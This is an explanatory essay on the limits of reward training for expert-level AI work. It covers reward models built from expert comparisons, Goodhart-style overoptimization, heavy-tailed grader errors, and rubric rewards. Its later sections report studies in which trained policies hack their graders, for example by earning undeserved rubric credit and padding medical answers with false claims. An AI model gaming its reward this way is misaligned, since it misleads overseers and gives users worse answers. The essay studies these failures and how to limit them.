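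Yin's results look more like a plateau. General-Reasoner, an existing model built from the same base model, was trained on about 230,000 questions with checked answers from many subjects. If ten of these questions were worth one conversation prompt, they would equal 23,000 conversation prompts. But General-Reasoner scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, while training on 1,000 conversation prompts was enough to reach 34.8. This is evidence for Ord's view, though it comes from a small model and a test of general helpfulness.

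A company could run the same comparison on expert work. It would train copies of a large model on ten thousand, a hundred thousand and a million varied checkable tasks, and keep anything resembling the final test out of the training. Experts would then grade each copy's research proposals blind. Grades that kept rising with every tenfold increase would support Anthropic, while grades that levelled off as scores on new checkable tasks went on rising would support Ord.

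For some of the proposals, the experts could also choose the research question and leave the model to plan the work. If the grades levelled off only when the model chose its own question, its working habits would have carried over but not its sense of what is worth doing. Adding more tasks with ready-made goals would then be unlikely to help.

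## Turning expert preferences into a single score

If practice on checkable tasks doesn't teach a model what is worth doing, a company can try to teach it using a reward model trained on experts' comparisons. Premise 4 of the argument for a limit is that such stand-ins for the expert's appraisal diverge from it during training. One possible reason is that no single number can express what an expert values. Another is that the number is slightly wrong and training makes the error worse.

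### Whether a goal can be a number

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, put forward the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to seeking the highest expected total of one number, the reward, received over time. In 2021 Sutton, David Silver and two colleagues at DeepMind went further, proposing in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward.

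Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that intelligent creatures pursue several goals that don't reduce to one. An animal has to respond to pain at once, but can put off eating for hours or days. Silver and colleagues had said that a single reward can be a weighted combination of several objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues answer that a weighted sum can never select some good compromises between them.

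Suppose an editor gives three drafts marks out of ten for accuracy and readability. Draft A gets 10 and 1, draft B gets 1 and 10, and draft C gets 5 and 5. The editor prefers C, since an article has to be tolerable in both respects. But no weighted sum ranks C first, because C scores 5 under any weights that add up to one, while at least one of the other drafts scores 5.5 or more. The editor could instead score each draft by the lower of its two marks, which gives C 5 points and the others 1. This score is also a single number, so the example shows a limit of weighted sums, not of scalar rewards in general.

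Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, such as those of a doctor who would never trade any safety for any amount of comfort. Few real doctors are that strict, but if such a doctor marks each treatment from 1 to 10 for safety and comfort, the score 100 × safety + comfort ranks the treatments correctly. The score fails once there is risk. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a point of safety lowers the expected score by only 0.0001 points, so a small gain in comfort outweighs it. The same happens with any finite weight if the chance is small enough.

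Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what preferences must be like for a reward to express them. They start from four classical conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the expert prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an expert who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: an expert who prefers A to B still does so when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
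- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The expected value of a single score can rank all options correctly if and only if the preferences meet all four conditions. The strict doctor's preferences violate continuity. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a constraint can violate both continuity and independence. For example, an investor may want the highest return available as long as the average loss stays below a limit.

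### Scores for steps and scores for whole works

Rewards in reinforcement learning often depend only on the current situation and the action taken. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed this way. One example is crossing a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

Adding up points for separate choices can't always express a preference about how those choices fit together. For example, a report may use "colour" and "centre" or "color" and "center", but shouldn't mix them. Suppose each spelling has its own points and both consistent versions total 10. The two mixed versions use the same four spellings, so their scores add up to 20, and at least one of them must score 10 or more. That mixed report does at least as well as a consistent one. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable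 behaviour in small artificial environments, and in nearly every setting rewards could express only some of these sets.

A score for the finished report avoids the problem, because the grader can see whether the spellings match. Only when the reward depends on the latest step alone do Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, about how earlier steps affect the value of later ones. If the reward can depend on everything so far, the four classical conditions are enough. Reward models for language models usually score the whole output, so Abel's result does not limit them. It would matter to a company that scored each step of a long project separately.

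Even when a correct reward exists, people may fail to write it down. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 expert practitioners to design rewards for a simulated creature on a small grid. The creature had to stay fed for as long as possible but could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Giving it one point for every step on which it was fed would have expressed the task correctly, but 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose best strategy differed from what they intended. They tended to rate how good each situation was, while the algorithm adds up rewards over time. For instance, if being hungry but not thirsty earns as much as being fed, the creature does best by standing at the water and drinking.

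A forum post, *Reward Is Not Enough*, argues that some skills need more than one reward. A young bird, for example, has to learn how to sing and decide how much to practise. Its reward for singing should rise as it improves, but its reward for practising should be highest when it sings badly. Rewarding improvement doesn't solve this, because a slow learner would give up. Birds have separate signals for singing and practising. A model that both chose research questions and worked on them could face a similar conflict, since a reward for successful experiments would steer it towards easy questions.

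### Hard choices and divided experts

Completeness is the condition that expert judgement seems most likely to violate. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that rule out incomparable values. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that some options are "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) uses Chang's theory to argue that an objective function can't always represent human decisions.

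Chang's main argument concerns small improvements. Suppose someone tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, improving the pie with whipped cream would make it tastier than the sorbet. But the person may like the pie better with cream and still find neither dessert tastier. No set of numbers fits these judgements, because the sorbet's score would have to equal both the score of the plain pie and the higher score of the pie with cream.

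A laboratory head may face the same difficulty in choosing between a safe project that will help patients and a risky one that could change the field. A slightly larger grant for the safe project wouldn't settle the matter. The difficulty could be that the head doesn't know which project is better. Chang argues that ignorance can't explain the dessert case, since people are the authority on what tastes good to them. That argument is weaker for research, where much of the difficulty is uncertainty about what will happen.

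Hard choices do less damage to reward training than Goodman's conclusion suggests. If two projects are on a par, choosing either is no mistake, so a score that arbitrarily favours one does no harm in a single case. But if a model advised thousands of laboratories and always recommended the safe project, the whole field would narrow, even though each recommendation was defensible. Separate scores for usefulness and ambition would avoid forcing a ranking, but somebody would still have to decide which project to fund.

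Besides limiting the accuracy that anyone can measure, disagreement between experts causes a similar problem. Suppose one editor ranks three drafts A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each editor is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no score can match the majority on every pair. Even without a cycle, a shared score can erase a minority view. If 60% of doctors prefer a cautious treatment plan and 40% a bold one, the cautious plan gets the higher score, and a model trained hard on that score will produce the cautious plan every time. Training a separate reward model for each expert, as *TIGER* does for researchers, avoids this, but each model then has far fewer comparisons to learn from.

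### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Experts find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a mark that means the same thing every time. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves these chances unchanged.

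To build the reward model, engineers take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They show it both answers from each comparison and adjust its parameters to make the rater's choice more probable, using a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the preferred answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point lower. After training on many thousands of comparisons, the model can score answers that no rater has seen.

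Paid raters often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At that rate, if every pair of outputs were equally hard to judge and the raters chose independently, each rater would pick the more popular output about 84% of the time.

The formula treats agreement among raters as a measure of how much better an answer is. If two versions of an essay differ only by a spelling mistake, nearly every editor will prefer the one without it, so the formula scores that version far higher, although the difference is trivial. If two other essays differ in the depth of their argument and editors split 60 to 40 in favour of the deeper one, the formula scores it only 0.4 points higher. Reward models trained this way may therefore give the least weight to the qualities that separate excellent work from competent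 work, if raters disagree most about those qualities.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, then used the smaller models' scores to improve a language model. They checked the results against the large model's scores, which they treated as the truth.

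They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the *KL divergence*. To calculate it, take outputs from the changed model, divide the probability of each by its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gain in true score followed

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β log d)

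best of n: gain = d × (α − βd)

In *best of n*, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. The constant α describes how quickly true quality rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. With best of n, the gain in true quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. The gain falls more slowly with reinforcement learning. The small reward model's score keeps rising after the peak, so a company that watched only that score would not notice the peak.

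Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it also predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the language model on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too.

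### Choosing the best of a hundred

To see how much quality is lost by choosing with an imperfect score, suppose a model writes 100 investment memos whose true quality follows a bell curve. A perfect score would pick the best memo, which is on average 2.51 standard deviations better than the model's typical memo.

Now suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, which also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the top score. The chosen memo's expected true quality is 1.77, 29% less than with a perfect measure.

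Whether 1.77 is enough depends on how good experts are. The imperfect score can match an expert whose typical memo is 1.5 standard deviations better than the model's. Matching an expert whose typical memo is 2.2 standard deviations better would take a more accurate score or more memos to choose from. With this kind of error, choosing from more memos always helps, but the imperfect score needs about 3,000 memos to do as well as the perfect measure does with 100.

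Independent errors that follow a bell curve therefore slow progress without reversing it. Gao and colleagues make the same point. Because true quality eventually fell, they conclude that their reward models must have had other kinds of error.

Rare large errors can produce such a fall. Suppose a grader marks 99% of memos perfectly but overrates the other 1% by ten standard deviations, regardless of their quality. Perhaps those memos contain a confident phrase that the grader has learned to associate with good analysis. The errors have almost the same standard deviation as before, but the results are very different:

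| Memos to choose from | Perfect measure | Bell-shaped errors | Rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.44 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.94 | 0.83 |

With ten memos, the grader with rare errors does better, because it usually overrates none of them. With 100, there is a 63% chance that it overrates at least one, and an overrated memo always wins. Beyond a few hundred memos, the results in the last column improve again, because several memos are overrated and the grader picks the best of them. The results would not recover if the errors varied widely in size, because the memo with the largest error would then win.

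A company would not see this problem in an average accuracy figure. The second grader scores 99% of random memos correctly and fails only when the company uses it to choose one memo from many. Whether reward training stops just short of expert quality therefore depends heavily on the grader's rare large mistakes.

### How heavy the tail of errors is

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and doing no better work. Such a model behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous undeserved score. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has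 no upper limit, weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model lets true quality rise without limit.

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful if true quality has a heavier tail than the error, but as the error's tail gets heavier, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a mathematical example of harm in which the errors are heavy-tailed and the largest tend to occur where quality is lowest. Something similar could happen if writers with weak arguments relied most on flattery and the grader rewarded it.

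The evidence on real reward models is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave to thousands of texts. The scores looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A deliberate search for text that the larger model would overrate raised the score by only about two points. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but those errors probably aren't independent of quality. Both models are also small and old by current standards, and a long project gives the model being trained many more ways to get a high score it doesn't deserve than a short answer does.

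Errors matter most among the best answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from a standard result about reward training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

probability under the starting model × e^(score ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty (unrelated to Gao's β). If β is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of an answer that scores 0.9 by a factor 148 times as large as for one that scores 0.4. Mistakes about poor answers hardly matter, because training makes those answers rare. In Zhang's calculations, a reward that put the best answers in reverse order looked acceptable at first, but results collapsed as training went on. A reward that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly came close to the ideal result with a moderate amount of training.

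This is good news for a company that can score the best answers accurately. But the starting model rarely writes excellent answers, so ordinary comparisons contain few examples of them. Contractors' opinions are also likely to be least reliable, and experts most needed, for telling excellent work from very good work.

### More comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons limits the possible gain. Gao and colleagues had found no neat formula for this. In Aouad's mathematical model, the largest possible gain is roughly

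σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. If K is smaller than log(pM), the company could train further. If log(pM) is smaller, the data can't support any more improvement, and further training will start to exploit errors.

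Because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, extra comparisons raise it much less as they accumulate. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit by only 12%. Doubling the limit from its value at 10,000 comparisons would take 10,000⁴ comparisons, or ten million billion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter model as the raters and up to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels contained no noise, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gains. But for the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well. The mathematical model assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about answers outside the comparisons, whereas real reward models generalise. It also excludes choosing new comparisons based on earlier ones, so a company might beat the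 limit by asking experts only about the cases where their answers would help most.

### Ensembles, fresh labels and stopping early

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same answer. The company can use their average or, more cautiously, the lowest score. Suppose two reward models each overrate 1% of memos, as in the example above. If their mistakes are independent, they both overrate only one memo in 10,000, so taking the lower score nearly solves the problem. But an ensemble, like a panel of experts, can't remove mistakes that all its members share, and reward models trained on the same raters' comparisons will share the raters' mistakes.

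In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested ensembles along with fresh labels. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest model's answers and trained a new reward model. A larger model again supplied the comparisons in place of human raters. After one round, heavy training drove true quality below its starting level, but fresh labels in later rounds prevented this. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

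Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, as did restarting the language model from its original version each time. A model that had already learned to exploit the reward was hard to repair. Averaging the scores of small reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one alone. When the reward models were about twice the size, averaging their scores worked almost as well as keeping all the comparisons. These larger models still had only 160 million parameters, so averaging the scores of today's much bigger models might work better still.

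Stopping early limits the damage from any kind of error. Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model did no more than stopping sooner would have, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. For best of n, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which choosing from more answers must eventually make results worse. It also tunes how hard to select, which clearly beats ordinary best of n. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward also prevents the catastrophe they describe, but a cap alone doesn't stop bad work from reaching the top mark.

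Stopping training when quality peaks preserves the model's gains but doesn't add to them. To find the peak, a company also needs a judge more reliable than the reward model. Experts could do this without reading millions of attempts. If they compared 300 pairs of outputs from successive versions of the model, without knowing which version produced which output, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, small enough to detect a large decline but not a small one.

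In each of the experiments by Gao, Wolf and Aouad, the large model that supplied the labels also defined true quality, so fresh labels brought the reward closer to the truth by design. A real company would face a difficulty that these experiments leave out, because human raters can be wrong. If they prefer a confident memo to a sound one, the next reward model trained on their comparisons will learn the same preference, and so will the models in an ensemble. Better raters could correct that mistake, but only if they can recognise the sounder memo.

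## Written grading criteria as rewards

A reward model gives a score without reasons. If it scores a confident memo higher than a sound one, the experts whose comparisons trained it can't inspect the model to correct the mistake. A rubric is easier to inspect because it lists what earns points, and an expert who disagrees with a criterion can rewrite it. Rubrics also let companies use reward training in medicine, science and writing by breaking a question such as "Is this good medical advice?" into narrower ones that a language model can usually answer more reliably.

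### From criteria to a score

The grader decides which criteria each attempt meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these verdicts into one number:

reward = (weights of desired features present + weights of faults avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

Suppose someone asks what to take for a severe headache. The rubric gives 5 points for saying which symptoms need urgent care, 3 for asking about other medication and 2 for naming a suitable painkiller. It deducts 4 for recommending an unsafe dose. Ignoring signs, the weights add up to 14.

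- An answer that covers urgent symptoms and other medication but names no painkiller, and so gives no unsafe dose, scores (5 + 3 + 4) ÷ 14 = 0.86.
- An answer that meets all three criteria but recommends an unsafe dose scores (5 + 3 + 2) ÷ 14 = 0.71.
- If the grader misses the unsafe dose, the same answer scores 14 ÷ 14 = 1.0.

If the grader misses such doses more than half the time, the unsafe answer gets a higher average reward than the safe one, so training will make the unsafe answer more likely.

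*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes grading software that subtracts penalties and divides by the positive weights alone. It would give these answers 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0. GRPO scores attempts at the same question relative to one another, so either formula gives them the same advantages unless the penalties outweigh the points and the software rounds a negative score up to zero.

Adding up points also hides differences between answers. An answer that covers only urgent symptoms gets the same score as one that covers only other medication and a painkiller, since 3 + 2 = 5. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from exam design that accounts for how well each criterion separates better attempts from worse ones. Averaged over four sets of questions, the resulting model scored 1.7 points higher than one trained with ordinary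 GRPO.

### Who writes the criteria

Rubrics come from education, where they help different markers apply the same standard, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Experts write the most trusted rubrics. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such work prohibitively expensive, so companies often have a language model write the criteria, sometimes from a reference answer. Criteria written by a model are cheap but may have little to do with the facts of the case or the mistakes people make in it.

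*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written training data, write grading criteria. Before writing any criteria, an expert reads several models' answers and restates what the user wants. For example, a user might ask for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A criterion based on the literal request would reward a list of beginners' vocabulary, which is too basic for this user. The expert then tests each criterion on the grader. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, but the grader counted "his heart" as a violation, so the expert rewrote the criterion to specify poetic alliteration. Finally, the expert edits the answer so that it should get a different verdict, and checks that the grader's verdict changes.

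Criteria can also be too narrow. If "recommends the right drug at a safe dose" were split into two criteria, an answer with the right drug at a fatal dose would earn half the points. Mehta and colleagues therefore advise dividing a task into the smallest parts that still mean something.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), at the investment company Vanguard, used much less of their experts' time. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* describes how they trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into a rubric of four criteria. They combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. When the model's attempts at the same query were grouped, scores differed within 44% of groups,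 compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward, so the model could learn from many more groups. Search results improved by up to 6%, though the automatic measure may account for some of that gain.

All these methods leave out tacit knowledge unless someone finds a way to put it into words.

### What rubric training has achieved

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) was an early demonstration of this method in medicine and science. The researchers had stronger models write rubrics from reference answers, then used the rubrics to reward a model with 7 billion parameters during training. For comparison, they trained the same model with a grader that gave each answer one overall mark. The best rubric version scored up to 31% higher than the comparison on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would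 raise a score of 0.24 to 0.31.

Mehta and colleagues used rubrics written by experts to train a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 tasks, mostly business writing and planning, with 10 to 40 criteria each. The share of criteria it met on new tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost level with a model about sixty times its size without this training. It also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, tests that other organisations had written and graded by their own methods. Its score for remembering instructions over a long conversation rose from 23.6% to 45.7%, even though every training task was a single request. A much larger model, trained in a simulated company, solved 36.8% of new tasks there, up from 25.4%.

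These gains are large for so few examples, but they came from single training runs. Most of the tasks tested whether a model could keep track of many requirements at once, which is useful office work but requires less judgement than deciding what the requirements should be.

Mehta and colleagues also didn't train a second copy on machine-written rubrics, so it is unclear how much the experts contributed. Another team had gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF using machine-written rubrics, but with a different model and method. The best evidence that experts write better criteria comes from a separate study that Mehta and colleagues cite, in which the same grader reached the right verdict about 27 percentage points more often with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones.

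### How a policy exploits its grader

Rubric training needs a model as the grader because it requires too many verdicts for people to give. In one of the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, the policy made five passes through 12,519 questions and answered each question 16 times per pass, which produced about a million answers. With around 26 criteria per question, the grader had to give some 26 million verdicts.

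Models make many mistakes when grading against written criteria, even when no policy is being trained to raise its score. Rao and Callison-Burch had Google's Gemini 3 Flash mark university chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria, and it agreed with the human markers on 78% of decisions. Giving it five marked examples raised agreement to 80.7%. When two models graded research reports, they disagreed on 14–15% of criteria about listing things or covering them in depth, but on 28% of criteria about critical analysis.

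In the Scale AI study, from May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what happens when a policy trains against such mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, using rubrics written by other models. They used two graders, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one that costs more to run (GPT-OSS-120B), and trained the model once with each grader on medical questions and once with each on science questions.

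They checked both graders against a panel of three leading models from different companies, none of which was used in training. On answers from the untrained policy, the strong grader agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and in most of its errors it gave credit where the panel gave none.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. They then calculated the share of that new credit, by weight, that went to criteria all three panel members said the answer did not meet.

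| Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical training with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the policy's newly earned credit was undeserved. The weak grader's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, so a more capable policy did not avoid the problem.

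The undeserved credit was of three kinds, in similar proportions for both graders:

- *Partly met criteria* (36%): the criterion asked for several things and the answer provided only some of them, such as naming a drug without the required warning.
- *Unstated content* (35%): the grader inferred something that the answer never said.
- *Loose matches* (29%): the answer mentioned a related idea or the general topic, and the grader accepted it as the specific point.

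The panel might also be wrong. On a separate set of answers marked by human experts, its members matched the experts no better than the strong grader did, so some of the strong grader's 15–21% may be the panel's errors. Panel error is a less plausible explanation for the weak grader's results, because the policy trained with that grader also eventually got worse on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.316.

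The researchers also found a measure that a company could use to stop training near the peak of the panel's scores without consulting a panel. They showed the policy the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rose and levelled off at about the same time as the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97.

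### Better scores and worse answers

A better grader did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy's answers before and after training with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but it preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it judged the answers without them.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
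|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more claims, including more false ones. This is a form of reward hacking in which the grader applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out much of what makes an answer good.

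No human doctors took part in this comparison, and the panel was given criteria to follow. Its instructions defined conciseness and relevance, required it to count false claims, and set the rule that a long answer with several errors should score below a short, accurate one. Those instructions may have exaggerated the preference for the untrained policy. But they are reasonable standards for medical advice, and almost anyone would consider an answer with more false claims worse. The decline was much smaller on HealthBench questions, at 0.24 points overall.

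The rubrics help to explain the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% rewarded the absence of errors or other faults, and no criterion had a negative weight. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

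### Why a list rewards completeness

This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list ten things a good answer should mention, but nobody can list every way it might mislead. If a model writes the rubric from a reference answer, it has access to what the answer includes but not to what its author considered and left out.

Faults are also harder to grade. A grader can confirm that an answer mentions kidney disease by finding one sentence, but has to check every claim to confirm that the answer contains no errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash judge the length of replies in 100 artificial conversations, it recognised 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

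Even with a perfect grader, a rubric that adds up points favours answers that include everything. Suppose three pieces of advice would each be useful to a patient who will remember only two. A good doctor would choose the two that matter most, but a rubric that gives points for each piece scores an answer with all three highest, whatever the weights.

A criterion about the whole answer can reward choosing what to include, for example "gives the two most important pieces of advice and no others". A length limit also helps, because the policy then has to leave some points out, and the weights determine which points earn the most reward. With either remedy, the rubric's author still has to use judgement to decide which pieces of advice matter most.

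### When models prefer AI writing to an expert's

Researchers at Meta found the same bias in writing (Li, Jin and colleagues, *Aligning Autoresearch*, October 2026). They removed one section from a well-written computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. A model then chose between the two versions, seeing each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 both served as writers and judges, and the judges preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons.

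A standard rubric strengthened the preference for the AI version, which scored higher every time when GPT-5.6 designed the criteria for each section. The criteria listed the claims, methods and results that the section should convey, so they rewarded summarising the whole paper and penalised authors for details they had left out on purpose. The length limit was not enough to make the rubrics reward choosing what to include.

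Li and colleagues treat these verdicts as mistakes, but they didn't have people compare the AI sections with the originals. Many researchers are poor writers, so a leading model may sometimes write a better section. It is safer to assume that the human text is better when it is fiction by Nobel laureates, and Meta's starting rubrics already favoured the human authors very slightly on that fiction.

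Meta's judges also seem to contradict Scale AI's, which preferred plain, short answers to ones full of detail. But Scale AI told its panel to look for padding and false claims, while Meta asked its judges only in general terms to consider clarity, precision, fit and substance. A model may be able to recognise overloaded writing but not count it as a fault unless told to.

### Learning the criteria from expert writing

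Meta's method, called RL-XAR, uses finished expert work to find out what the grader should look for. Nobody has to explain why the work is good. The process has five steps:

1. One model reads a paper with a section missing and writes four to six weighted criteria for that section.
2. Another model uses the criteria to grade both the expert's original and an AI replacement.
3. A third model sees where the experts lost and rewrites the instructions for producing criteria. The instructions have a maximum length, so it can't simply keep adding rules.
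4. The first three steps repeat for several rounds, and the researchers keep the instructions under which the experts do best.
5. The policy trains on the resulting rubrics, and the process starts again with its improved writing as the competition.

In the first trial, on papers that the revising model had not seen, the experts began 4.2 points behind the AI on a ten-point scale. After five rounds of revision they led by 2.8 points, more because the AI's marks fell than because the experts' rose. The new criteria gave the most weight to keeping out material that belongs in another section, and counted leaving things out as a sign of good judgement. So a rubric can reward selection, and a model can derive such a rubric from examples. Researchers similarly drew out the cues that neonatal nurses had been using but could not name.

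Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized model, and had GPT-5.6 grade the results. In the table, the human originals have a score of 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

Each model's paper score is its lowest across three successive rubric sets. One round of training raised the policy's score on the first set to 11.0, above the human originals, but lowered its score on the second from 10.4 to 7.0 and left its score on the third unchanged. The policy had learned to satisfy one set of criteria at the expense of other qualities. A second round, using both of the first two sets, reversed the drop and raised its score on the third set from 8.4 to 9.6. The policy never trained on the third set,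 so that gain is the best evidence that its writing improved. But Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 9.6 on that set, so the policy's lead over it came from the rubrics the policy had trained on.

Rubrics can miss changes that any reader would notice. Training on stories lengthened the policy's average sentence from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors. A simple program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, paragraphs and punctuation brought the average down to 20 without lowering the rubric score.

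The Wikipedia result was much weaker. Li and colleagues suspect that the policy, or the grader used in training, was not capable enough. Another likely reason is that the policy had to write about fairly obscure subjects from little more than a title and a heading, and training on a reward can improve how it chooses and arranges facts but can hardly supply facts it never learned.

The researchers also compared the trained and untrained versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained version 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on stories. Results this lopsided are very unlikely to be due to chance. They show that training improved the policy's writing, but not that it reached the level of the human authors. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the Meta researcher Jason Weston claimed in September that the team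 had "solved the AI slop problem". The paper, published a month later, calls the human checks small and preliminary, and says the rubrics may still be biased towards Meta's model.

### Who chooses the experts

RL-XAR addresses part of premise 4, that stand-ins for an expert's appraisal stop matching it under training. With RL-XAR, experts don't have to explain their standards or read a million attempts. When the policy learns to exploit one set of criteria, comparing its work with the experts' again in the next round can expose the fault.

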